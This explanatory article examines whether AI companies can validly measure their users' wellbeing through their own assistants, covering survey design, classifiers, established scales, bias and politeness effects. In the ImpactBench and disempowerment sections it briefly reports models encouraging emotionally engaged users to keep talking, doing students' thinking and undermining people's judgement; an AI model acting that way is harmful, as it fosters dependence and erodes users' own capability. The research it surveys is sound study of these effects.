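# Can an AI assistant validly measure the wellbeing of the people who use it?

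## What wellbeing is and how an assistant could measure it

An AI assistant, such as Anthropic's Claude or OpenAI's ChatGPT, is a program built on a large language model that answers questions, drafts text, writes code and holds conversations. Both companies have begun to study their users' wellbeing. Anthropic's *How people use Claude for support, advice, and companionship* (2025) explained that people turn to AI models as coaches, counsellors and even romantic partners, so the company needs to learn how the models affect their emotional lives. Anthropic's *Wellbeing and AI use* (December 2026) opened with the question "Is AI good for the people who use it?"

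An assistant gives a company a cheap way to try to measure its users' wellbeing, because it already talks with them at any hour and in their own languages, and the company already has records of what they used it for. The traditional method costs far more. The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries that publishes standards for official statistics, repeats in *Measuring subjective well-being* (2025) its earlier advice that ideally a trained interviewer should ask the questions in person, using cards that show the answer scale. But a company that uses its assistant this way is measuring its own product's effects with that same product, and it benefits if the result is good.

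### The components of wellbeing

Wellbeing is how well a person's life is going, including satisfaction with life, everyday feelings, relationships and a sense of capability. Governments often use the word more broadly to include income, safety and clean air. Questionnaires mostly measure what the OECD calls subjective wellbeing, which is how people experience and evaluate their own lives. The OECD divides it into three components.

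Life evaluation is a person's considered judgement of their life. The standard question, in the OECD's *Core and extended survey modules* (2025), is "Overall, how satisfied are you with life as a whole these days?", and people answer on a scale from 0 to 10. The phrase "these days" is deliberately vague because the question is meant to measure this overall judgement rather than current mood.

Mood is part of affect, the feelings a person has had over a specific, short period. People report affect by rating how they felt yesterday ("How about worried?") on a scale from 0 (not at all) to 10 (all of the time).

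Eudaimonia, a Greek term for living well, covers whether people find their lives meaningful and feel competent and free to act. Researchers usually ask people how far they feel that "the things you do in your life are worthwhile", again on a scale from 0 to 10. The sense of capability falls under eudaimonia. Relationships are harder to place, because the OECD counts satisfaction with them among the judgements of particular areas of life but leaves most other questions about them to its separate work on social connections.

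These components can move in opposite directions. An assistant that takes over tedious work might leave someone calmer each evening but, over a year, less sure that they accomplish anything. An average of the two scores could then show no change. Similarly, *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (Phang, Lampe and colleagues, 2025), a joint study by OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab, reports that participants in a four-week trial were less lonely by the end but also socialised less. Whether that counts as good for them depends on which outcome the company prioritises, and it should choose that outcome before it sees the data.

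### Four ways to collect the data

An assistant can have up to three roles in a study of this kind. It is always the thing assessed. It is also the instrument if it asks people the questions, and the analyst if it turns their answers or chats into scores.

The simplest method is to ask users questions inside the product. Van Swearingen, Hull and colleagues (2026) studied 1,284 new users of Ash, a mental health chatbot whose maker employs most of the research team, in *Functional outcomes and naturalistic engagement with a purpose-built conversational AI*. The app offered a short questionnaire, with one question per topic, after the first session and again four weeks later. Average life satisfaction rose from 4.96 to 5.46 out of 10. The study assessed Ash and used its app to deliver the questions, but the wording was fixed and the researchers analyzed the answers with ordinary statistics.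 A chatbot that asks the question in its own words during a conversation becomes the measuring instrument in the full sense.

An AI interviewer goes further because it chooses its own follow-up questions. For Anthropic's *What 81,000 people want from AI*, a version of Claude interviewed 80,508 Claude users in 70 languages within a week. It asked set questions and adapted its follow-ups to each reply. Claude-powered classifiers then sorted the replies into categories, and Claude picked out representative quotations for staff to review. The interviews were more about hopes and fears for AI than about wellbeing, but they show how much an interviewer's questions can affect the answers. Many people began by talking about productivity and mentioned time with their families only when the interviewer asked why they wanted to be more productive. A different follow-up might have drawn a different answer.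 ThePrint, an Indian news site, pointed out that the interview covered positive visions first and that the interviewer was Anthropic's own product, both of which Anthropic had acknowledged.

Researchers can also look for signs of wellbeing without asking users anything, by using a conversation classifier, a model that labels chats for signs of a state such as distress or dependence. Phang and colleagues built 25 of them and ran them on over 3 million ChatGPT conversations. Five broad classifiers screened each conversation for themes such as loneliness and dependence, and twenty narrower ones then looked for particular signs, such as the assistant calling the user by a pet name. Anthropic's *Disempowerment patterns in real-world AI usage* (2026) analysed 1.5 million Claude conversations for cases in which the AI undermined people's own judgement. In this method a language model assesses the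 assistant, and it may be the same model. The main advantage is scale, and the weakness is that the user never gives an answer. Official statisticians do not let one member of a household answer wellbeing questions for another, and a classifier has less information than a spouse would, since it has only what the person typed.

The last method links a survey to usage logs, the company's records of when, how long and for what each person used the assistant. OpenAI did this in the same project. A pop-up on the ChatGPT website offered eleven multiple-choice questions, 4,076 people responded, and the researchers linked each response to the user's internal identifier. Survey answers may reflect how people see themselves more than what they do, so logs help by recording actual use, while the survey can cover what happens after a session ends. Anthropic (2026), in the June edition of its Economic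 Index report, said it introduced a user survey because it had "previously lacked visibility into Claude's impact outside of user sessions". If people write the questions and do the analysis, the assistant can be assessed without taking part in the measurement. However, only the company can link the survey to the logs, because it holds them.

Companies also mix these methods. *有了AI之后，你过得更好了吗？* (2026), from the Chinese business site 虎嗅网, reports that Anthropic's December study used a questionnaire, interviews and usage data, and that Claude scored the attitudes people expressed in the interviews. One party does not have to hold every role, though. Anthropic has let three outside research groups investigate their own questions using roughly 250,000 Claude conversations, although they did so through Anthropic's own analysis tool.

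### Reliability and validity

A reliable measure gives nearly the same result as long as nothing has changed. One way to check reliability is to ask each person several questions on the same subject and calculate Cronbach's alpha, which rises towards 1 as the answers to the different questions move together. *Living with AI Companions* (2026), a two-wave survey of users of the character-chat app Character.AI, averaged the answers to six wellbeing questions and reported an alpha of 0.88 in the first wave and 0.89 in the second. With six questions, an alpha of 0.88 corresponds to an average correlation of about 0.55 between pairs of questions.

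Another check is to ask people the same question twice. Van Swearingen and colleagues report figures that imply a correlation of about 0.53 between a person's life satisfaction at the start and four weeks later. The correlation is below 1 partly because of noise and partly because people's lives really changed, and a single question cannot separate the two.

Validity is the degree to which a measure captures what it is supposed to capture, for the use that someone makes of it. Researchers look for it in several ways:

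- Face validity: the question plainly concerns the thing of interest.
- Convergent validity: the measure agrees with other measures of the same thing. In a group of around 400 people, Phang and colleagues found that those who called ChatGPT a friend also set off the broad emotional classifiers more often.
- Construct validity: the measure behaves as theory predicts. Dissatisfaction with a job predicts that people will quit, and dissatisfaction with a marriage predicts divorce.

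Questions about life satisfaction do rather well by these standards. People use answer scales differently, but the OECD describes a research consensus that the data are meaningful.

That record does not carry over automatically to a chatbot's questions, because a measure is validated for a particular use. Even in official surveys, the method of asking affects the answers. People report higher wellbeing by telephone than face to face, and recent comparisons find that they report lower wellbeing on the web than by either method, though the gap may be small. High reliability does not rule out this kind of bias. If a person raises all six answers by half a point to be polite, the answers still agree with one another as well as before. If only some people do this, alpha goes up.

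### When bias spoils a comparison

A simple model helps to keep the problems apart:

answer = true state + bias + noise

Noise is error that varies haphazardly from one answer to the next, because of a bad night or a slip of the finger, for example, and it averages out over many answers. In the Ash study, individual answers on life satisfaction had a standard deviation of 2.74 points, which with 1,284 people leaves an uncertainty (standard error) of about 0.08 in the average. With 80,000 people it would be about 0.01. Bias is error that pushes answers in one direction, and it does not shrink as the sample grows. If the bias is 0.4 points, a huge survey will give a very precise average that is still off by about 0.4.

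Most questions about AI and wellbeing involve a comparison, for example between heavy and light users. Subtracting one group's average from the other's gives

difference in answers = difference in true state + difference in bias

plus a remainder of noise that a large sample makes small. If the bias is the same in both groups, it drops out. Differential bias, an error that is larger for some groups than for others, stays in and looks exactly like an effect.

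Suppose that heavy and light users of an assistant both have a true wellbeing of 7.0, and that people are politer to an assistant they rely on. If politeness adds 0.5 to heavy users' answers and 0.1 to light users' answers, the survey will show a false benefit of 0.4 from heavy use. These numbers are invented, and real ones can only come from experiments, but an error of 0.4 would be almost as large as the improvement of 0.5 in the Ash study.

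| Case | Heavy users | Light users | Difference in answers | True difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unequal bias, no effect | 7.0 + 0.5 = 7.5 | 7.0 + 0.1 = 7.1 | +0.4 | 0 |
| Equal bias, no effect | 7.0 + 0.5 = 7.5 | 7.0 + 0.5 = 7.5 | 0 | 0 |
| Unequal bias, real harm | 6.6 + 0.5 = 7.1 | 7.0 + 0.1 = 7.1 | 0 | −0.4 |

The last row is probably the one to worry about most, since a company that finds no difference has little reason to look again.

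The bias cancels only if it adds the same amount everywhere on the scale, but someone who already answers 10 cannot go higher. If one group's answers are much nearer the top than another's, the same urge to be polite will raise them less.

Comparisons over time run the same risk. Over the four weeks in which Ash users became more satisfied with their lives, their agreement that they and Ash were working towards shared goals also rose, from 3.38 to 3.64 out of 5. If people answer more generously as they warm to the app, part of the improvement is bias, and a before-and-after design cannot show how much. Classifiers can be biased too. Phang and colleagues note that if one message is enough to flag a whole conversation, long conversations are more likely to be flagged by mistake, so people who write at length will look more troubled than they are.

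### Three different claims

"Our users are doing well" can mean several things, and evidence for one often doesn't support another, as the Ash data illustrate.

The most modest claim is about how users are doing, for example that new users of Ash averaged 4.96 out of 10 for life satisfaction. To support such a claim, a company needs a sample that resembles its users and a benchmark from people who answered the same question in the same way. If everyone adds half a point to their answer, the average is half a point too high, because no second score is subtracted to cancel the bias. The Ash sample may not resemble its users as a whole, because it includes only people who filled in an optional questionnaire both times, and half of them used the app on 19 or more of the 28 days.

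A stronger claim is that use is associated with wellbeing. Among people who started at the same level, each additional ten days of using Ash was associated with about 0.27 points more life satisfaction at week four. *Living with AI Companions* reports that sustained companionship on Character.AI predicted lower wellbeing. Each finding can be true of the app's own users. Supporting such a claim requires data from people with different amounts of use, and any bias in the wellbeing measure must not vary with use. Even then, the direction of causation is unclear, since people who feel better may have more energy to use the app, and lonely people may seek out a companion.

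To show that use changes wellbeing, which is the claim most readers take away, a study has to estimate how the same people would have fared without the assistant. The Ash study had no comparison group, and people often start using a mental health app at a low point from which many would have recovered anyway. Random assignment deals with this because it makes the groups alike on average at the start. In *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 625 ChatGPT users to give up AI assistants for either fourteen days or one. The fourteen-day group ended up less lonely and spent more time with other people.

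Randomisation supports causal claims only about what the researchers randomised. In the OpenAI and MIT trial, researchers randomly assigned people to voice or text and to a type of conversation, but participants chose how long to spend. The finding that longer use went with more loneliness is therefore still an association, as OpenAI's *Early methods for studying affective use and emotional well-being on ChatGPT* (2025) acknowledges. Random assignment also does not equalise bias between groups. People who have just given up ChatGPT for two weeks know that they have, and may guess what the researchers hope to hear.

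## Choosing what to measure and how to check the questions

A company has to decide what it wants to know before it writes any questions. Thumbs-up ratings, satisfaction with a chat, mood at the end of a chat and return visits are all very easy to collect through an assistant. *Evaluating Text-based Conversational Agents for Mental Health* (Gong, Wen and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 132 studies and sorted their measures into attributes of the chatbot (such as accuracy and safety), the user's experience of it (such as satisfaction, closeness and time spent) and changes in the user (such as life satisfaction, depression and sleep). The four easy measures describe the user's experience, so they don't show whether the assistant changed the user's wellbeing.

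A thumbs-up rates one reply, and people can like replies that do them no good. Anthropic found that users gave higher approval ratings to chats with more potential to disempower them. Satisfaction with a chat measures how someone feels about the service, so a person can be delighted with the help they got on a resignation letter while being miserable about the job.

Asking about mood at the end of a chat comes closer to measuring wellbeing, because everyday feelings are part of it. But the answers cover only moments just after someone has used the product, and only people who stayed long enough to respond. The OECD's questions about feelings cover the whole previous day, and the OECD advises survey teams to spread interviews over all days of the week.

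Return visits are the most ambiguous of the four. A person may come back because the assistant is useful or because they no longer feel able to manage without it, and the log looks the same either way. In the experiment by Zhao and colleagues, people became less lonely when they gave up AI for two weeks. A company's dashboard would have recorded that break as a loss of engagement.

It is better to choose what to measure based on the change that would matter. If the worry is that people lose confidence in their abilities, the outcome to measure is their sense of capability, and the OECD already has a statement for it: "Most days I get a sense of accomplishment from what I do". If the worry is isolation, the outcome to measure is loneliness.

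### The established scales

| Instrument | Questions and answers | Score | Period covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| OECD life satisfaction question | 1 question, 0 to 10 | The answer itself; 4 or below counts as low | "These days" |
| Satisfaction With Life Scale | 5 statements, 1 (strongly disagree) to 7 (strongly agree) | Sum, 5 to 35 | None stated |
| WHO-5 | 5 statements, 0 (at no time) to 5 (all of the time) | Sum × 4, 0 to 100; below 50 counts as low | Past two weeks |
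| UCLA Loneliness Scale, Version 3 | 20 questions, 1 (never) to 4 (always), nine of them reverse-scored | Sum, 20 to 80; higher is lonelier | None stated |
| Three-item loneliness scale | 3 questions, 1 (hardly ever) to 3 (often) | Sum, 3 to 9; higher is lonelier | None stated |

The 2025 edition of the OECD guidelines recommends three core questions, which take about a minute to answer. They cover life satisfaction, whether the things one does are worthwhile, and average pain over the past seven days. If there is room for only one, it should be life satisfaction. The OECD moved its questions about yesterday's feelings out of the core, partly because they need at least 2,000 respondents, and ideally 5,000, for people's unusual days to average out. A small study of an assistant should therefore not rely on them.

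The Satisfaction With Life Scale measures the same overall judgement with more questions. Three of the statements in Diener's *The Satisfaction with Life Scale*, such as "I am satisfied with life", concern the present. The other two concern the past, such as "If I could live my life over, I would change almost nothing". Few people will change their answer to that within a month, whatever an assistant does for them, so the scale probably suits long studies better than short ones.

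The WHO-5, a five-statement questionnaire from the World Health Organization, covers how often in the past two weeks people felt cheerful, calm, active and rested, and how often interesting things filled their days. The two-week window makes it convenient for a trial that lasts a few weeks. Doctors also use it to screen for depression. If someone skips a statement, the OECD says to treat the whole score as missing.

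The UCLA Loneliness Scale is the longest of these instruments. In *A Short Scale for Measuring Loneliness in Large Surveys* (2004), Hughes, Waite and colleagues cut it to three questions for telephone surveys: how often people lack companionship, feel left out and feel isolated from others. Many studies call the result the "UCLA 3-item" scale, but Britain's Office for National Statistics corrected its own use of that name in a 2025 notice added to its *Measuring loneliness* (2018).

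Gosling, Colle and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring loneliness*, gave the long and short versions to 1,742 French midwifery students. The two versions behaved very similarly as continuous scores. But when they were used to divide students into lonely and not lonely, the short version did not reproduce the long version's classifications accurately enough, and the share of lonely students varied strikingly with the cut-off. A company that reports what percentage of its users are lonely should therefore fix the cut-off in advance and report the average score too, because the choice of cut-off can greatly change the percentage.

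### Borrowing questions or writing new ones

The errors of an established scale are already documented, and results from other people are available for comparison. About 89% of OECD countries collect life satisfaction in official statistics, so a company can compare its users with people of the same age and country if it asks in the same way. Even small changes make comparison harder. In *Changes in social isolation and loneliness prevalence during the COVID-19 pandemic*, a Japanese team offered five answer options in 2020 and four in 2021, so it had to merge two options before comparing the years. If a change is unavoidable, the OECD advises giving the old and new versions to comparable halves of the sample to measure the effect of the change.

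General scales respond to everything in a person's life, and an assistant is usually a small part of it, so its effect is hard to detect. Suppose an assistant raises life satisfaction by 0.1 points, and answers vary between people as much as they did in the Ash study. A trial would then need about 11,800 people in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the effect. Most university teams could not recruit that many people, though a large AI company could.

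Researchers can write new questions that directly address what people use AI for, and Anthropic wrote its own for its December study. But a question like "Has the assistant made your life better?" requires people both to judge how their life is going and to guess how it would have gone without the assistant, which they have never observed. It is safer to ask about a state or an action without mentioning AI, for example "In the past two weeks, how often did you finish something difficult without help?" People who don't use the assistant can answer this too, so there can be a comparison group.

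van der Maden, Okopnyi and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting Experiential Differences Between LLM Versions Using Psychometric Scales*, tried existing scales unchanged. They randomly assigned 39 people to a journaling app that ran on either Claude 2.0 or the newer Claude 3.5 Sonnet, then measured reflection, emotional awareness, motivation and psychological needs. Every scale favoured the newer model, but no difference was statistically significant. The researchers took the consistent direction as a sign that off-the-shelf scales can pick up such differences. It is weak evidence, because the largest effects were about a third of a standard deviation, and detecting those reliably takes roughly 130 people per group. The scales also covered how one session felt, which is closer to user experience than to wellbeing.

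For most studies, the sensible compromise is to use an established scale as the main outcome and a few new questions as secondary ones. The established scale should come first in the questionnaire, because the OECD warns against asking about life satisfaction straight after questions that stir emotion or suggest a standard to judge by. Several questions about what AI has done for someone could do both.

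### Checking a new questionnaire

Cronbach's alpha shows how well the answers to several questions go together, but it also rises with the number of questions. For k questions with an average correlation of r between pairs,

alpha = k × r / (1 + (k − 1) × r)

Among the midwifery students, alpha was 0.93 for the 20-question loneliness scale and 0.80 for the three-question one. Those figures imply average correlations between questions of roughly 0.40 and 0.57, so the long scale's higher alpha came from its length. A scale can also have a high overall alpha when one part of it is unreliable. In *Beyond contextual stressors*, a study of prison officers, the UCLA scale had an alpha of 0.89 overall, but the part meant to capture lasting, trait-like loneliness had only 0.52, so conclusions about that part alone would be unreliable. An alpha very close to 1 is also a bad sign, since it often means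 that the questions are paraphrases of each other.

Scores should also stay similar when people's lives haven't changed much. In *UCLA Loneliness Scale (Version 3)* (1996), Russell reported a correlation of 0.73 between scores a year apart. For a new questionnaire, a gap of a week or two is more informative because less will have changed in people's lives. The questionnaire fails this check if people's rankings change between rounds for no reason they can name. This is the main check on noise for a single question, because alpha requires at least two questions.

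Next comes agreement with an established scale. The long and short loneliness scales correlated at 0.675 among the students. Noise in either scale pulls a correlation down, and dividing by the square root of the product of the two alphas corrects for it:

0.675 / √(0.93 × 0.80) ≈ 0.78

Carnegie Mellon University lists an uncorrected correlation of 0.82 for 229 adults aged 50 to 67, so the level of agreement depends on the group. A new loneliness questionnaire that correlated at 0.2 with the UCLA scale would be measuring something else.

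A questionnaire that agrees with related measures can still be invalid if it also correlates strongly with measures of different things. Gosling and colleagues checked that loneliness scores did not depend heavily on age or money troubles. An AI company has to rule out influences that are harder to separate from wellbeing, such as liking for the product, enthusiasm for AI, and a cheerful temperament. If scores for "wellbeing with AI" correlate at 0.7 with liking the assistant and at 0.3 with life satisfaction, the questionnaire measures customer satisfaction more than wellbeing.

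The hardest check is whether the questions work equally in different groups, which psychologists call measurement invariance. They model the answer to each question as

answer = starting level + slope × true satisfaction + noise

and test for equality in stages. The same questions must belong together in every group (configural invariance), the slopes must match (metric invariance), and so must the starting levels (scalar invariance). Unequal starting levels are a form of differential bias, so they make a comparison of averages misleading.

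In *Life satisfaction around the world*, Swami, Stieger and colleagues (2025) ran these tests on the Satisfaction With Life Scale with 56,968 people in 65 nations and 40 languages. The structure and slopes matched everywhere. The starting levels matched fully across age groups and genders, but only partly across languages and across all but three national groups. In a review they cite, 10 of 11 earlier studies comparing nations found no support for equal starting levels. One possible reason is that people have different things in mind. In one comparison, Germans discussing the scale mentioned basic needs such as a place to live, while Chinese participants mentioned good living conditions such as a high income. Within one country, the Netherlands, Joshanloo (2022) found in *Do Cross-Group Differences in Life Satisfaction Reflect Measurement Bias or True Differences* that the scale had equal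 slopes and starting levels across age, education and national background among 5,369 people.

Neither study compared heavy and light users of AI, so a company has to run that test itself. For example, when rating the statement "I can solve most problems on my own", a heavy user may count problems solved with the assistant, while a light user may not. The starting level of that statement would then be higher for heavy users, and the test could detect this because the other statements would not shift with it. But if heavy users raise all their answers equally, perhaps out of politeness, the test can't distinguish the shift from real satisfaction.

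### People who mark everything high

Some people mark high numbers whatever the question. This creates correlations between questions that have nothing to do with each other, an error that researchers call shared method variance. Suppose that people's answers to two unrelated questions would vary with a standard deviation of 2 points, and that each person also adds their own amount of generosity to both, with a standard deviation of 1. The correlation between the answers will be

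1² / (2² + 1²) = 0.20

although the true correlation is zero. If the questions are "How helpful is the assistant?" and "How satisfied are you with your life?", the company has an encouraging chart and no finding. The same problem weakens the journaling study, since the same 39 people filled in every scale. If the group with the newer model happened to contain more generous markers, all the scales would have moved together.

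Mixing questions worded in opposite directions reduces the effect of a tendency to answer every question too high or too low. If someone adds half a point to every answer on the 20-question UCLA scale, the eleven ordinary questions raise the total by 5.5 and the nine reverse-scored ones lower it by 4.5, so the total rises by 1 point instead of 10. The OECD's affect balance, average positive feelings minus average negative feelings, works the same way. The Satisfaction With Life Scale and the WHO-5 lack this protection because all their statements are positive. However, reversing questions can introduce wording effects. *Psychometric Evaluation of Three Versions of the UCLA Loneliness Scale* reports that later research found these effects had confounded the apparent sub-scales of the 20-question version.

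Another correction uses a marker question, one with no plausible link to the subject, such as how much people like the colour green. Its correlation with the other answers estimates the shared error. If helpfulness and life satisfaction correlate at 0.35, and the marker correlates at 0.20 with both, the corrected figure is

(0.35 − 0.20) / (1 − 0.20) ≈ 0.19

This works only if the marker is unrelated and people rate green as generously as they rate their lives. Where possible, it is better to take the two quantities from different sources, such as hours of use from the logs and life satisfaction from a survey. Analysts should also look for people who gave the top answer to both "happy" and "sad", but the OECD notes that such screening misses subtler answering habits.

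### Scoring the model instead of asking people

Researchers can also test how the model behaves without involving its users. *Open Benchmark of AI Impact on Humans (ImpactBench)*, by Archiwaranguprok, Kirkland and colleagues, is the broadest example. It has 809 metrics, each a single behaviour labelled good or bad for people. A language model writes three situations per metric, with one version for a teenager and one for an adult. Another model then plays the user in a conversation with the model under test, and a judge model decides whether the behaviour occurred. Testing ten models takes 809 × 6 × 10 = 48,540 conversations.

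The models showed the desirable behaviours in 68.7% of tests but avoided the undesirable ones in only 53.1%. They did worst on learning and skills, often because they did the student's thinking. In emotional conversations they almost always encouraged the user to keep talking, and passed the test for avoiding this only 1.7% of the time. The best and worst models were 38.6 percentage points apart on avoiding harm, but only 15.9 points apart on being helpful.

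These scores can show which of several models does more of something under the same pressure, even before anyone uses them. No person answers any questions, so politeness towards the company can't bias the scores. But the method has its own measurement error. In MIT Media Lab's *Introducing the Open Benchmark of AI Impact on Humans (ImpactBench)*, the judge model matched the majority view of outside experts in 83.3% of cases, a kappa of 0.67 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The experts agreed much less with one another, and they barely agreed on some metrics.

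The scores do not measure how users are doing. The simulated users had hidden goals meant to draw out bad behaviour, and internal experts rated 70.9% of sampled conversations as putting significant or extreme pressure on the model. As the MIT Media Lab points out, the failure rates are therefore not rates in ordinary use. The lab also tested models without the memory, instructions and safeguards of a finished product. Most importantly, the label "good" or "bad" on each behaviour is a prediction, based on research and expert judgement, about how that behaviour affects people.

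Such predictions can fail even for simpler outcomes. In *ChatBench*, a dataset of 7,336 conversations between people and AI, a model's accuracy when working alone did not predict how accurate people were when they worked with it. A benchmark like ImpactBench is more useful for deciding what to ask users. The poor scores it reports on learning, for example, are a good reason to measure users' sense of competence.

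## When the assistant asks: politeness, candour and demand effects

A question that passes every check for reliability and validity can still get different answers depending on who asks it. Diners may tell a waiter they enjoyed a meal that they disliked. If people are as polite to software, an assistant that asks about its own effects will get ratings that are too high. But people may also feel freer with a machine than with a person, and tell an assistant things they would hide from a human interviewer. Experiments support both ideas, though some provide much stronger evidence than others, and both effects could occur in the same interview.

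### Politeness to computers

In the classic test, Nass, Moon and Carney (1999, *Are people polite to computers?*) asked 30 people to work on a task with a text-based computer and then rate how well it had done. Ten people gave their ratings on that same computer, ten on paper, and ten on a second, identical computer. The second computer made it possible to separate politeness towards the machine being rated from any general effect of answering on a screen. People who answered on the machine they had worked with rated it more highly than either of the other groups did, and their ratings varied less. A second study, with another 30 people and computers that spoke, found the same.

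In the spoken version, the computer tutored people, tested them and then praised its own performance. When a person says they did well and asks what you think, it is polite to agree. People apparently did the same with the computer, even though they were expert users, and they firmly denied it afterwards. So a company can't measure politeness by asking its users whether they were being polite.

If polite answers bunch near the top of the scale, the smaller variation also makes it harder to distinguish people who are doing well from people who aren't. It shrinks the standard error too, so the biased average looks more precise than an average of candid answers would.

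The studies were very small, however. With n people in each of two groups, the smallest difference that a study has an 80% chance of detecting is roughly

2.8 × √(2 / n) standard deviations

For ten people per group this gives 1.25, which a correction for small samples raises to about 1.3. On the life satisfaction question in the Ash study, that would be about 3.6 points out of 10. A difference between two groups of ten must also reach about 0.9 standard deviations in the sample to be statistically significant, so a significant result from a study of this size probably exaggerates the true effect.

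FORRT, a group that catalogues replications of published studies, lists one replication under *Are People Polite to Computers?* and records it as failed. In that experiment, Leichtmann and Nitsch (2020) had 107 students in Germany chat for about a minute and a half with Pepper, a humanoid robot. Then Pepper, a different robot or a tablet asked them to rate Pepper. The average likability rating was 3.05 out of 5 when Pepper asked, 2.78 when the other robot asked and 3.09 when the tablet asked. None of the differences was significant.

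This is good evidence against an effect as large as the original one, but the study could easily have missed a moderate one. With about 36 people per group, it could reliably detect only differences of around 0.7 standard deviations or more. The gap between the two robots was 0.41, in the direction that politeness predicts, with a confidence interval from −0.07 to 0.88. The tablet result is harder to explain by politeness, since people who answered on the tablet had the least social reason to flatter Pepper but rated it just as highly. However, the chat was about pets and favourite colours, which may have given people little to be polite about.

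No published experiment seems to have repeated the three-way comparison with a language model as the thing rated. *Tell Me About Yourself* (2019) comes fairly close, though it predates today's models. It reported that a survey chatbot called Juji drew richer answers without making the answers more positive. But Juji was there to run the survey, and participants had not relied on it before.

*Exploring Human-LLM Conversations* (2024) found that users often thank language models, typically in their last message, which is when an end-of-chat survey would appear. Thanks also became more common up to about the fourth turn. *Is It Good to Say "Thank You" to ChatGPT?* examines whether thanking a chatbot makes people rate it more highly. It prompted some users to thank a chatbot for its reply, then compared their ratings of that reply with other users' ratings. The study varied whether users said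 thank you, but it does not show whether it matters who asks for the rating.

The effect on an assistant's ratings is probably well below one standard deviation, but nobody knows how far below. Even a bias of 0.2 standard deviations would have equalled about 0.55 points in the Ash study, slightly more than the whole improvement in life satisfaction.

### What people admit to a machine

The case for letting a machine ask the questions starts from social desirability, people's tendency to give answers that make them look good to whoever is asking. Chang and Krosnick (2010), in *Comparing Oral Interviewing with Self-Administered Computerized Questionnaires*, put 332 students one at a time into a soundproof room. A random half answered a political questionnaire on a computer, and the rest answered the same questions from an interviewer over an intercom.

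One question was whether the federal government should give African Americans more help or less. Among white students, 49% told the interviewer that it should give more and 16% that it should give less. On the computer, 36% said more and 38% said less. The experiment can't prove which answers were sincere, but other results favour the computer. Chang and Krosnick checked how well 38 political attitudes predicted which presidential candidate a student preferred. Of these, 29 were significantly better predictors in the computer group, and none were in the intercom group.

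Chang and Krosnick also cite earlier findings that are closer to wellbeing. People reported happier marriages by telephone than by post, and patients who had had prostate cancer surgery reported more personal problems and worse health by post. If those patterns hold for life satisfaction, people will tend to report higher satisfaction to a human interviewer than on a form.

However, the computer in this experiment only displayed questions and recorded the answers. It never replied, so the result supports using a web questionnaire more than it supports using a chatbot.

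*Social reactions toward people vs. computers* (Aharoni and Fridlund, 2007) describes a mock job interview given to 40 students over loudspeakers. They all heard the same distorted recording of a man's voice, but half were told beforehand that the interviewer was human and half that it was an artificially intelligent program. Students smiled during about 13% of the questions from the "human" and 8% of those from the "computer", and they filled silences after 47% and 28% of the questions, respectively. The groups differed even though only about a third of the "human" group believed that they were talking to a person.

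So people seem to work harder at the impression they make when they think a person is listening. That fits with people being more candid with machines, but Aharoni and Fridlund counted how often students smiled and filled silences, not how much they admitted. They also found no reliable difference in how students rated the two interviewers, though the study was too small to detect anything but a large difference.

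Good news did change the ratings. Students who learned that they had got the job rated the interviewer as more likeable, whatever they believed it to be. The "computer" averaged 4.0 out of 7 after an acceptance and 2.2 after a rejection. An assistant that encourages people during an interview and then asks them to rate it is likely to get higher ratings for the same reason.

Evidence from current systems is thinner. In *AI Telephone Surveying* (2025), most respondents said they were at least as comfortable talking to an AI interviewer as to a human about money, crime and violence. But only six people in the second round, and none in the first, preferred the AI, and people who feel comfortable may still not answer honestly. *Disclose with Care* (2026), an experiment with 188 people, suggests that people can also be too candid. Those interviewed by a chatbot on a sensitive topic often gave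 more personal information than the study needed. When an AI tool helped them edit the transcript afterwards, they removed identifying details and the quality of the data held up. A company that interviews its users about their wellbeing could offer the same tool, but it should count the edits, because people might also remove embarrassing answers.

### Candour about oneself and about the questioner

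These two lines of research don't contradict each other, because they concern different questions. People risk little embarrassment by telling a chatbot that they have been lonely, because no human is listening who might gossip or look at them differently at work. But telling the chatbot that it has made them lonelier means criticising whoever asked, and if people are polite to machines, they have a reason to soften that answer.

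| Question | A human researcher asks | The user's own assistant asks |
|---|---|---|
| "How often do you feel lonely?" | People may understate it to look well | People may be more candid |
| "Has the assistant made you more or less lonely?" | People have little reason to protect the assistant | People may be kinder than they would be elsewhere |

People may admit more unhappiness to an assistant than to a human interviewer, and may also rate the assistant more generously when it is the one asking. If both tendencies are real, an assistant's interviews will make people seem less happy, and the assistant more helpful, than a human's interviews would. The assistant's results would be more flattering to the company, even though the answers about unhappiness were more honest. Evidence that people open up to AI therefore doesn't show that their ratings of it are accurate.

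How conversational or humanlike the assistant is also affects people's answers. *Mic Drop or Data Flop?* (2025), a review of AI voice interviewers, describes work by Rhim and colleagues in which more conversational chatbots got people to disclose more about themselves but also slightly increased social desirability bias. Krajcovic, Demcak and Kuric (2026), in *Talking Surveys*, cite a study in which humanlike agents encouraged people to talk about themselves but made them less willing to share sensitive health information. In their own experiment, 80 people in Britain answered follow-up questions from either a chatbot or a lifelike talking avatar, and those who spoke to the avatar gave more detailed answers. The extra detail is useful, but it is little evidence about bias, because people can still shape a detailed answer to be polite.

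A more humanlike assistant may therefore bring back some of the embarrassment that a silent form removes. The advantage Chang and Krosnick found for a computer could be smallest for the assistants people most like talking to.

### What a language model adds

An AI interviewer's choice of follow-up questions can steer the answers. Suppose a user says, "It's been a rough month, though the help with planning was nice." The interviewer could reasonably ask what made the month rough or what the planning help made possible, but the two questions lead to very different transcripts. If the model asks about the positive part even slightly more often, that bias will be repeated across thousands of interviews and will look like a finding about the users.

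People also tend to accept an interviewer's interpretation of what they said. In *AI-Assisted Conversational Interviewing*, Barari, Angbazo and colleagues (2026) ran a web survey of 1,800 people in which chatbots asked for elaboration and sorted open answers into categories during the conversation. Answers became more detailed, but the chatbots assigned slightly too many categories because respondents tended to agree with them even when a category did not fit. People in a wellbeing interview may agree in the same way when an assistant asks, "So it sounds as though this has taken some pressure off you?"

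Explaining a view can also change it. Ohio State University's *AI Interviews Deepen Survey Responses But May Also Shape Opinions* describes an experiment in which people justified their views on immigration and tariffs to an AI interviewer. When the researchers asked again later, those views had become slightly more polarised, by 0.064 on immigration and 0.045 on tariffs. Similarly, a user who spends ten minutes explaining how an assistant has helped may come away more convinced that it has. An easy precaution is to ask the fixed wellbeing questions before the interview.

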